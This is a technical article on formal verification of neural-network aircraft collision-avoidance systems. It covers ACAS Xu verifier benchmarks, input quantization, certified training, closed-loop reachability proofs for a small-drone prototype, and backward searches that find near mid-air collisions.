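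The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks as they grow, so it doesn't give a run time for a particular trained network. This construction also needs one input per variable, so a five-input network built this way could encode only five variables, which have 32 combinations of true and false. Even networks built to be hard are often manageable. In the 2026 contest, four tools decided all 100 queries made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The choice of method still mattered a great deal, since NNV found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 queries.

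### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex decided 166 queries about the ten ACAS Xu rules in a total of ten days and timed out on five more. Its deepest search, for φ8, nested 69 splits, far fewer than 300. By 2021 verification was faster but still slow for some rules. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) credits nnenum as the first verifier to handle φ1 to φ4 within ten minutes per query, but nnenum still needed 1.7 hours for φ7.

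| Rule | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 2.7 hours on average for 41 networks, 4 undecided | under 3 seconds for each of 45 networks |
| φ5 | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| φ6 | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| φ7 | undecided | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| φ9 | 28 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| φ10 | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

The 2026 times exclude the tool's start-up time. The list they come from numbers the queries without naming the rules, but the pattern of answers is consistent with the rules being in order from φ1 to φ10.

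The faster run on φ7 also showed that the network breaks this rule, which forbids strong turns when loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away. Boniol and colleagues found that the corresponding ACAS Xu table obeys the rule, so the fault probably lies in the network, although the network was trained on a different table.

Faster hardware explains only part of the gain. PyRAT used a graphics processor, but nnenum proved φ6 in 36 seconds on 64 ordinary processor cores, nearly 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. Even if Reluplex used a single core, the extra cores would make nnenum at most 64 times faster. Most of the rest must come from better algorithms.

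VNN-COMP includes 186 ACAS Xu queries, which test properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. In 2026 each query had a limit of 116 seconds, which kept the whole set within the six hours the rules allow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same six-hour cap for 2025.

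| Tool | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Total, 2026 | Penalties, 2026 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 185 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | not entered |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 | 183 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 | 186 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 | not entered |
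| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 | not entered |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 | 110 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 | 161 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 | not entered |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 | not entered |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 | not entered |

Tools were penalised for wrong answers and for counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate was penalised because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The 115 proofs SobolBox reported are based on sampling, so they are not formal proofs.

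The problem is solved for these networks and rules, but a new collision-avoidance network might be harder to verify. This problem is old, its queries are public, and the teams choose their tools' settings. Half the queries also appear to be easy, since SuperSimple decided that many by searching for a counterexample and computing linear bounds once or twice, without splitting anything.

Writing a verifier now takes less work too. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second overall, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

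Checking all 3.4 million boxes in the small-drone study would have taken a four-thread job a year and a half. At these speeds of one to three seconds per box, one machine would take 40 to 120 days. The check could well take less time, because the study's networks have half as many ReLUs as those for ACAS Xu.

### More hardware and less repeated work

The pieces of a split query are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time without weakening the guarantee. The speedup is limited, however. In the worst case each extra unstable ReLU doubles the work, so 1,024 processors offset only ten of them. Pieces also differ in difficulty, so the other processors can sit idle while one finishes a hard piece. Parallel splitting is most useful for a few hard queries, such as the three boxes for which Irfan's team used 96 threads. With millions of easy boxes, it is simpler to give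 each processor its own boxes.

A graphics processor can speed up the checks further by bounding thousands of boxes at once. The bounds are looser than those from a linear program, so the tool usually needs more boxes, but each takes very little computation. Rounding is also harder to control on a graphics processor. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point rounding for runs on an ordinary processor, and use the graphics processor for scale.

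Verifiers can also avoid bounding the same region twice. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the part of a box where a bound has already proved the property. In the small network from the earlier hand calculation, the linear relaxation gave h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so the margin is at least 0.6 − x₁. This bound is inconclusive for the whole square, but it proves the property wherever x₁ is below 0.6, leaving only the strip from 0.6 to 1. In that strip each ReLU's input lies between −0.4 and 2, the triangles are smaller, and the new lower bound on the margin is 0.27, which proves the rest. Two calculations replace a tree with three leaves. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the method cut problem size and run time by more than half when the α,β-CROWN team verified the stability of neural controllers. The method is still sound, though clipping takes some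 time on every box.

Engineers can save work in a similar way when they compress a network they have already verified, for example by rounding its weights. If no score changes by more than d anywhere in the box, the margin between two scores shrinks by at most 2d, so a proof with a margin above 2d still holds. In the small network, changing x₁ + x₂ to 1.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ alters the COC score by at most 0.1. The worst margin was 0.6, so it remains at least 0.5 and no new proof is needed. If the change is too large for this argument, the verifier can recompute the bounds at the leaves of the old tree of splits and split further only where a leaf fails. The result is as sound as a fresh proof, but someone must have kept the margins or the tree, and the old splits may no longer be useful after heavy compression.

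Bounding d is itself a verification query, one that compares two networks. The 2026 contest included 50 queries called "isomorphic ACAS Xu". The name suggests pairs of networks with the same layout, but the organisers had no description to publish. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 queries and PyRAT decided 40.

### Rounding the inputs first

Jia and Rinard avoid analyzing ReLUs. They round every input to the nearest value on the table's grid before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so they can verify it by running it on all of them.

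Two networks were trained on a table of 860,672 states, made up of every combination of 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four values for each of two speeds. The smaller network has 250 ReLUs and the larger has 700.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, rule φ9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Enumeration, rule φ9 (60 states) | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
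| Enumeration, all states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Once the outputs for all states are stored, they can be checked against any number of rules. The method works for any type of network, and if the enumeration runs on the flight software, the result includes rounding errors. The extra step slows the network by about 2%.

The small-drone prototype has 121 million grid states. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, a single processor core would get through them in about a minute.

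The method loses the network's smooth behaviour between grid points. Rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which is almost 1,600 ft sideways at a distance of 20,000 ft. The original table has the same flaw when it uses the nearest stored state. Jia and Rinard ran no simulated encounters of their own and rely on earlier simulations in which such a table still avoided collisions effectively. A finer grid would reduce the jumps, but doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs would produce 32 times as many states.

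Rounding still leaves a robustness problem. The advisory is constant within each cell by construction, but a small sensor error can push the input into the next cell. To check robustness, an engineer has to list every cell that the error box touches and compare their advisories. This calculation is short and exact, so it seems worth considering for a new network with five inputs. It is less convenient for the existing ACAS Xu networks because their training grid is not public. Jia and Rinard had to build their own table from a modified HorizontalCAS, and they tested only property φ9.

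### Networks that are easier to verify

The larger of the two networks agrees with the table on 1.7 percentage points more states, but ReluVal took 275 times as long to verify φ9 on it. Designers who use ordinary verifiers therefore have a reason to accept a smaller, slightly less accurate network, particularly if something else catches its errors.

Certified training can also make the checks easier. Its loss includes a bound on the worst output over a small box around each training point, which pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds. The evidence comes from image classifiers. The 2026 contest report gives these results for one seven-layer design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each row covers 10,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and ε is a change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

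| Network | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |

The wider network is more accurate but harder to verify, so fewer of its correct answers are proven robust. Training for the larger ε leaves few timeouts but makes the network much less accurate. A collision-avoidance network would face a similar tradeoff near decision boundaries, where the table itself changes its advisory over a short distance. Training that discourages such changes could make the network easier to verify but worse at choosing advisories.

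### Where the difficulty returns: camera images

All of this progress depends on the network having few inputs. Many small drones carry a camera instead of radar, and a network that works from images has thousands of inputs. That is too many to split, so the verifier has to rely on bounds and on splitting ReLUs, in networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters instead of about 4,000.

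None of the image-based networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is meant for drone collision avoidance, so the nearest evidence comes from other vision tasks. The last column gives the result of the tool that decided the most queries in 2026.

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | What varies | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | camera position or angle, very slightly | 99 of 100 |
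| Classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | pixel brightness | 178 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | pixel brightness | 160 of 200 |
| Judging the distance of a vehicle ahead (cGAN) | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | distance and four scene variables | 20 of 21 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 0.2 million | position, heading and two scene variables | 60 of 60 |

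The high MetaRoom score is for very small perturbations, in which the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a drone's vibration would move it. The photograph sets are somewhat harder than the raw data because the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple bound could verify. α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 queries on an object detection network, whose task is closer to spotting an intruder. But the team had replaced most of the original YOLO detector with a much smaller network, and the images are only 52 pixels wide.

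Shares like these also count both proofs and counterexamples, and counterexamples are much easier to find. On a set of traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45 queries and no tool proved any. Tools can also give conflicting answers. In the 2025 results for CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 of the 200 queries as proved and α,β-CROWN reported 29 as refuted, so their results must conflict on at least 19.

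Besides taking time, checks on image networks are hard to specify. For a network with five inputs, an engineer can describe an intruder 2,000 ft away by giving a range of distances, but nobody can write down the set of pixel values that show such an intruder. Most image queries therefore test only whether small changes in brightness alter the output, although haze, glare or an unfamiliar aircraft would change the image far more.

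The cGAN and taxiway networks reduce the number of inputs by including an image generator. For the distance task, the generator turns a distance and four scene variables into an image, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Five inputs are few enough for input splitting to work again, and an engineer can state the property in metres. α,β-CROWN decided 20 queries, proving 8 and refuting 12.

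One could analyse a drone's detect-and-avoid camera in the same way, with the intruder's position as an input to the generator. The proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover an aircraft against the sun if the generator never produces that picture. A counterexample might also be a picture that no real camera would take.

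## Proving that an encounter never ends in a near collision

Even if the network is locally robust at every moment of an encounter and matches the table, the encounter can still end in a near collision, because a turn only helps if the ownship has enough time and speed to get clear.

A network can keep an aircraft safe without being robust. Suppose it wrongly advises a strong right turn for one second and a strong left turn for the next. An aircraft flying at 186 ft/s ends up on its old heading, about 10 ft to the side of its old path, which rarely matters when the intruder is thousands of feet away. One of the small-drone networks was robust in only 67% of the volume tested, yet Irfan and colleagues proved, under strict assumptions, that an aircraft following the advice of the whole set of networks avoids near mid-air collisions.

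Such a proof must cover the closed loop, which includes the aircraft's motion as well as the network. Irfan's team used Julian and Kochenderfer's forward reachability method, which starts from every state in which an encounter can begin and computes, second by second, every state that could follow.

### The method

The method divides the state space into cells, which are small boxes of intruder position and relative heading. It then keeps a list of the cells that an encounter could be in:

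1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, find every advisory that the network can give somewhere in the cell.
3. For each of those advisories, use the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible state one second later.
4. Mark every cell that the box overlaps as reachable in the next second.
5. Stop and report "unsafe" if a marked cell is an NMAC cell. Stop and report "safe" if the marked set has stopped changing. Otherwise go back to step 2.

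Step 2 uses the verifier to answer one query per advisory in each cell, such as whether weak left can have the best score anywhere in the cell. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer had 74.1 million cells, 40 networks and five advisories, which makes 14.8 billion queries. ReluVal answered them in 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds each. The queries are fast because few ReLUs change state within such a small cell.

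The method over-approximates the system in two ways. If two advisories are possible in a cell, the method treats both as possible at every point in the cell. If the box from step 3 overlaps only a corner of a cell, the method marks the whole cell. A "safe" result therefore holds for the real network under the assumed motion, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. The usual response is to repeat the analysis with smaller cells.

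The stopping rule extends the proof to encounters of any length, which matters because two aircraft at the same altitude may stay there. While τ counts down, different networks take over, so a set that stays the same for one second may still change later. Once τ reaches zero, the same networks and equations apply every second, so if the set stays the same for one second, it will never change again. The HorizontalCAS set stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached zero. Convergence isn't guaranteed in general, and Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for a repeating cycle if it doesn't occur.

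### The equations of motion

Let u_own and u_int be the two turn rates in radians per second, with left turns positive. Both aircraft hold their speed and turn rate for one second. Measured from the ownship's old position and heading, their new positions are:

x′_own = v_own · sin(u_own) / u_own

y′_own = v_own · (1 − cos(u_own)) / u_own

x′_int = x + v_int · (sin(ψ + u_int) − sin(ψ)) / u_int

y′_int = y + v_int · (cos(ψ) − cos(ψ + u_int)) / u_int

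When a turn rate is zero, the fractions take their limiting values and the aircraft flies straight. The network needs the intruder's position relative to the ownship's new position and heading, so the last step shifts and rotates the coordinates. With dx = x′_int − x′_own and dy = y′_int − y′_own, the new state is:

x ← dx · cos(u_own) + dy · sin(u_own)

y ← dy · cos(u_own) − dx · sin(u_own)

ψ ← ψ + u_int − u_own

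τ ← max(0, τ − 1)

The speeds stay the same, and the advisory just given becomes the previous advisory. The networks take x and y instead of distance and bearing because the update in polar coordinates would also need a square root and an arctangent, which are hard to bound tightly.

The ownship may turn at any rate within δ of the advised rate, where δ is a parameter, and the intruder may turn at up to δ in either direction. With δ = 0.1 °/s, for example, a weak left advisory allows left turns at 1.4 to 1.6 °/s.

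Irfan and colleagues define a strong turn as 3.0 °/s in their text, but their table of turn rates for the closed-loop analysis lists 3.5 °/s. The table also gives strong turns the opposite sign to weak turns in the same direction. Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier paper has the same entries, so the later team probably copied them. The signs look like a misprint, but the rate could affect the result. If the software used 3.5 °/s, the proof for δ = 0 would not cover an aircraft that turns at 3.0 °/s. Of the values of δ they tested, only 0.5 °/s gives a range that includes both rates.

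### One cell, one second

Take the earlier example of an intruder crossing from left to right, 30 seconds from collision, with speeds of 186 and 142 ft/s. It is 5,580 ft ahead of the ownship and 4,260 ft to its left. Suppose the cell around it is 100 ft square and one degree wide in heading, and the verifier finds that the network can advise either COC or strong left there. With δ = 0 and strong turns of 3.0 °/s, the equations give these boxes one second later, rounded outwards:

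| | Now | After COC | After strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (ft) | 5,500 to 5,600 | 5,314 to 5,417 | 5,518 to 5,627 |
| y (ft) | 4,200 to 4,300 | 4,058 to 4,159 | 3,764 to 3,870 |
| ψ (degrees) | −90 to −89 | −90 to −89 | −93 to −92 |

Under COC, the ownship flies 186 ft forward and the intruder flies 142 ft to the right. Under strong left, the ownship moves almost the same distance but also turns three degrees. That turn accounts for most of the change in the intruder's relative position.

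If the neighbouring cells are also 100 ft square, each box overlaps four of them, so one cell leads to eight. For each advisory, the method treats a block of 200 by 200 ft as reachable, although the box fills only about a quarter of it. The method repeats this rounding every second, so the marked set spreads faster than real aircraft could.

Even a small δ adds to this spread. With δ = 0.1 °/s, the heading range after COC is −90.2 to −88.8 degrees, which overlaps three one-degree cells instead of one. The marked headings can therefore spread by a full degree each way every second, although the relative heading can drift by at most 0.2 degrees in that time.

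Bounding the motion loosens the result further. Julian and Kochenderfer find the lowest and highest values of each term in the equations separately and add them up. The bound on x may therefore come from one intruder heading and the bound on y from another.

### Results for the small-drone prototype

Irfan's team first used a grid with 136 divisions in x, 140 in y and 360 in heading, or 6.86 million cells. The divisions were finer near the NMAC region and along the approaches to it. ReluVal took about three hours per network, and the analysis was inconclusive.

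The team then increased the divisions to 334 in x and 288 in y, which made 34.6 million cells. ReluVal took about four hours per network, only a third longer than before, although there were five times as many cells. No NMAC cell was reachable, and the intruder was always at least 1,000 ft away horizontally when vertical separation was lost. When the team ran the same analysis on the original table, using the nearest stored state, it could prove a minimum horizontal separation of only 781 ft.

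In these runs, the intruder could be anywhere on the grid 100 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, or could enter at the grid's outer edge at any later time. In a separate experiment, both aircraft were at the same altitude from the start and the intruder always entered at the edge. The results below are the proven horizontal separations in feet. A value under 500 ft does not rule out an NMAC.

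| δ (°/s) | Different altitudes, network | Different altitudes, table | Equal altitude, network | Equal altitude, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 992.5 | 540.8 |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 922.0 | 485.4 |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 820.1 | 459.6 |

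The network passes in every case where the table passes, and in three where the table does not. Encounters at equal altitude are easier to prove safe because the intruder starts about seven miles away, whereas in the other experiment the intruder may start almost directly above or below the ownship.

The results for different altitudes give the separation when τ reaches zero. The algorithm is meant to continue until the set stops changing, but the paper's plots for this experiment end when τ reaches zero, and the text doesn't report how the separation changes afterwards.

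HorizontalCAS was similarly sensitive to δ. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of 1,046 ft with δ = 0, but a slightly larger δ made an NMAC reachable. The proof for VerticalCAS, whose equations are linear, was much more tolerant and held even when the ownship's acceleration differed from the nominal value by up to 5 ft/s².

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers one of the 72 speed pairs in the table's grid, with the ownship at 186 ft/s (110 knots) and the intruder at 142 ft/s (84 knots). The drone is therefore faster than the aircraft it has to avoid, but small drones will often be slower. When Julian and Kochenderfer set the two HorizontalCAS speeds equal, they could not prove safety. They also warn that the method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that manoeuvres as well as the ownship, because it could chase the ownship.

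With δ = 0, the intruder never turns. A turn of 0.1 °/s would move it only about 110 ft off its straight path in 30 seconds. An aircraft ordinarily turns at about 3 °/s, six times the largest δ tested. The ownship must also fly straight under COC, although that advisory is supposed to leave it free to manoeuvre.

These limits are much narrower than those used to compute a table. The HorizontalCAS table allows intruder turns of up to 1 °/s and ownship turns of up to 1.5 °/s under COC, but it weights them by probability. Reachability analysis treats every permitted motion alike, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a case in which the aircraft would probably never follow the accelerations that lead to a collision, but a reachability analysis would still classify the system as unsafe. Widening δ to cover all possible flight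 would therefore make the proof fail without showing how likely a collision is.

The analysis also assumes perfect sensing and immediate compliance. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed one of these assumptions on each of their own systems. For VerticalCAS, they let the pilot lag by up to three seconds and follow any recent advisory. NMACs became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice when the pilot seemed to ignore it. For HorizontalCAS, they modelled a 5% position error by enlarging each cell before finding its advisories. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right advisories, whatever the previous advisory.

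If the network is robust enough to give the same advisory throughout the enlarged cell, the sensor error doesn't change the advisory, and the marked set stays smaller.

The proof also assumes that the system detects the intruder at the outer edge of the grid, 36,656 ft away, unless the intruder is on the grid at the 100-second mark. Julian and Kochenderfer tested how late HorizontalCAS could start. They could prove safety when the intruder first appeared outside a circle reaching 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it. With a circle reaching only 10,000 ft ahead, an NMAC was reachable.

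The method checks positions only once per second. At these speeds the aircraft close at no more than 328 ft/s, so between checks the separation can fall at most 164 ft below its value at the check nearest in time. The network's smallest result at equal altitude, 820.1 ft, therefore leaves at least 656 ft. The table's 540.8 ft at δ = 0.3 leaves only 377 ft, so it does not rule out an NMAC between checks.

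### Why 1,000 ft against 781 ft does not rank them

The two numbers are lower bounds on the closest approach, not measurements of it. With the table, the proved bound is 781 ft, so the closest approach the model allows could be 800 ft or 1,500 ft. With the network, it could be any distance from 1,000 ft up.

The choice of grid alone can change these bounds by more than the 219 ft between them. On the coarse grid, the team could not prove 500 ft for the same networks that reached 1,000 ft on the fine grid. Over-approximation may also weaken the table's bound more than the networks'. The table's advisory switches wherever the nearest stored state changes, and these boundaries follow a different grid from the cells. If more cells contain two or more advisories as a result, the marked set spreads faster. The paper gives no count of such cells, so this is only a possible explanation.

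Which one has the larger proved separation also depends on the encounter. At equal altitude with δ = 0, it is the table, with 2,756 ft against 2,601 ft.

Simulated encounters could help settle the question because each one gives an upper bound on a system's minimum separation. If the table let an intruder come within 900 ft in a simulation that met all the assumptions, its worst case would be closer than the network's. This would compare only worst cases at one pair of speeds, and it wouldn't show which system has fewer collisions in ordinary traffic. Irfan and colleagues conclude more modestly that the network does not appear to degrade safety, and their results support this for the cases they tested.

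### Other ways to follow an encounter forward

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) criticise the grid method for checking only separate instants and for analysing cells that no encounter can reach. Their method follows boxes of states from the start of the encounter and bounds the motion throughout each second, in ten steps. It also allows for computing time by having an advisory based on one second's position take effect in the next. To keep the number of boxes manageable, it merges the closest boxes that share an advisory, which makes the bounds looser but still sound.

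The analysis covered the five public ACAS Xu networks for equal altitude. The ownship flew at 700 ft/s, and the intruder, first detected 8,000 ft away, flew in a straight line at 600 ft/s. The starting positions and headings were divided into 198,764 boxes, and any box that could not be proved safe was split up to twice more. After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was lowest, around 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right.

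Some of the remaining 9.7% cannot be safe under any advisory, so a better network could not fix them. In an exactly head-on encounter at these speeds, the aircraft meet about six seconds after detection. The ownship flies straight for the first second, and a strong turn for the rest of the time moves it about 490 ft sideways, just short of the required 500 ft. A longer detection range could give it enough time to turn.

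In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In their simplified vertical model, the intruder tries to hit the ownship but can't accelerate as hard. They compute the critical states, in which the ownship can still escape but only if it acts correctly now. Only about 185,000 of 23.2 million cells were critical, so the verifier could ignore the rest. Their small network, trained by trial and error, passed in 21,400 of the critical cells. More than 90% of the other critical cells had a counterexample, meaning that a hostile intruder might be able to force a collision from there. Random encounters seldom tested this weakness, because only 9.9% of them entered a critical cell.

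*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a similar idea to remove the time limit without tracking reachable cells. The method starts with a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each state. A separate proof shows that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. The verifier then only has to check that the network follows the rule at every input from which safety is still possible. A property of individual inputs can therefore guarantee a safe encounter, but only if, unlike local robustness, it is derived from the aircraft's motion.

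The method was tested on vertical collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs, against intruders in level flight and without clear-of-conflict (COC) advisories. Each network corresponds to a different previous advisory. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each, and the other six had counterexamples. The method needs a proved envelope as a starting point, and one already existed for vertical manoeuvres.

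*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) takes a more general approach that reduces the error that builds up from rounding to whole cells every second. It treats the network and the equations of motion, repeated for every time step, as one long calculation. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, bounds later states as linear functions of the starting state, which tracks which positions and headings can occur together. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound to split either a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. With the same number of splits, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

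CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 standard benchmark problems. It proved the property in six of them and computed the reachable states in the other four, where the property doesn't hold. One problem models a unicycle that steers and changes speed, with equations much like those of a turning aircraft. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on it, an earlier solver of the same kind took 3,941, and CORA took 13. The unicycle's speed is a state variable, so a similar analysis of a drone would not need to assume fixed speeds.

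However, none of the 12 problems is a collision-avoidance system. CLIPPER models a single network whose output steers the vehicle directly, while the drone system picks the best of five scores and then switches networks. CLIPPER also covers a fixed number of steps, at most 50 in these tests, and checks only separate instants, not the time between them.

Even tight bounds loosen over many steps. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore splits the time span, working forward from the starting states for some steps and backward from the unsafe states for the rest. If the two resulting sets of states don't overlap, no encounter can go from a starting state to an unsafe one. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) report in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that their combination of forward and backward analysis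 significantly outperforms earlier methods on a set of benchmarks.

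## Collisions found by other analyses, and why the results differ

The proof for the small-drone prototype covers one pair of speeds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to cover every speed in the training range of the public ACAS Xu networks, which is 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. They found encounters that end in an NMAC even though the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

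### Working backwards from a collision

Forward reachability has to follow every way an encounter can begin, while Bak and Tran start from the collision and work out what could have led to it. Their starting region, a circle with a radius of 500 ft, has about 1/15,000 of the area that ACAS Xu covers, which extends to 60,760 ft.

Bak and Tran also round the state of the encounter before passing it to the network, which they call state quantisation. They round the relative position, the heading and the two speeds, whereas Jia and Rinard had rounded the network's own inputs, distance and bearing. All states in one cell therefore get the advisory that the network gives at a single representative point. Finding that advisory takes one run of the network and no verifier. The position cells are squares, whose straight sides suit the geometry in the steps below.

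1. Divide the collision states into pieces. The coarsest version used 4 position squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 vertical cases, or 1,267,200 pieces.
2. Undo one second of flight. While the turn rate is constant, the new positions and velocity components are linear functions of the old ones, so the calculation can run in reverse without approximation.
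3. For each of the five advisories that might have come before, run the matching network on every quantised state in the resulting set. Keep the states where it gives the advisory just undone, and discard the others.
4. If a kept state is more than 60,760 ft away, stop. The encounter has a valid start, so the quantised system is unsafe.
5. If no states remain, nothing leads to this piece and it is safe. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the states that remain.

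In one vertical case τ stays at zero throughout, and in the other it rises by one second with each step back.

The forward method marks whole cells as reachable, but here step 3 keeps only the part of the cell that overlaps the computed set. Rounding errors therefore don't build up, and the paths belong to the quantised system, though they might not occur in the original one. To check, Bak and Tran take a starting state from each path and simulate it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, Bak and Tran halve one of the cell sizes and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the quantised system is safe or a collision in the original one.

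A proof for the quantised system does not carry over to the original networks, and Teuber and colleagues object to quantisation for this reason. Their objection does not apply to the collisions, which Bak and Tran reproduced on the original networks.

### Advisories that cause a collision

The search found its first collisions within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one, the ownship flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots) and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind on the left at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots).

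| Time (s) | Advisory from this moment | Distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | COC | 61,462 |
| 7 | weak right | 54,540 |
| 54 | strong right | 7,604 |
| 58 | weak right | 3,418 |
| 60 | strong right | 1,299 |
| 61 | NMAC | 254 |

If the ownship had kept flying straight, the intruder would have crossed behind it and passed about 4,300 ft away on the right. But the networks issued right-turn advisories for 54 seconds, which turned the ownship almost 90 degrees and brought it back into the intruder's path.

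The search traces this encounter backward, starting from the collision at 254 ft. Reversing one second of flight under a strong right advisory puts the intruder 1,299 ft away. The network used when the previous advisory was weak right outputs strong right there, so the search keeps this state. After sixty more steps back, the intruder is 61,462 ft away, beyond the system's range, and the search stops.

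Bak and Tran take this as a warning about the usual measure of risk, which compares the number of NMACs with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

Random simulation also tends to miss the less obvious failures. In 100 batches of 1.5 million equal-altitude encounters, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in an NMAC. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In the simulated equal-altitude collisions, every intruder flew at 928 ft/s or faster, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s.

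That slower encounter is the most realistic of the four that Bak and Tran describe in detail. The intruder flies at 231 knots and the ownship at 66. In the other three, the intruder flies faster than 600 knots, the maximum that the ACAS Xu standard covers. Late in the slow encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees although it has hardly moved. At that moment the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

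### Why the small-drone prototype passed

In their most favourable case, Irfan and colleagues made nearly the same assumptions about flight and sensing, yet proved that no NMAC was reachable. The two analyses differ in several other ways.

| | Public ACAS Xu networks | Small-drone prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45, with 300 ReLUs each | 50, with 150 ReLUs each |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 186 ft/s |
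| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 142 ft/s |
| Position inputs | distance and bearing | x and y |
| τ | counts down to zero, or zero throughout | counts down from 100 s, or zero throughout |
| Initial states | intruder more than 60,760 ft away | anywhere on the grid at τ = 100 s, or at its edge later |
| Intruder motion | straight | straight when δ = 0 |
| Outcome | NMACs in the original networks | no NMAC reachable |

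Speed is probably the most important difference. In all four collisions described in detail, the intruder is between 1.2 and almost 10 times as fast as the ownship, whereas the prototype's ownship is faster than its intruder.

Bak and Tran's proofs support this explanation. When they fixed the ACAS Xu speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, as in HorizontalCAS, the quantised system was safe. The proof took 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, at most about a hundredth of the 227 CPU-hours needed for the earlier HorizontalCAS analysis. The quantised system was also safe for every intruder speed when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, they found a collision with the original networks. It was barely a collision, with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart when they lost vertical separation.

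The choice of coordinates may matter too. The small-drone networks take x and y as inputs, which change smoothly when an intruder passes behind, so they avoid the jump in bearing. The relative heading still jumps at 180 degrees in both sets of networks.

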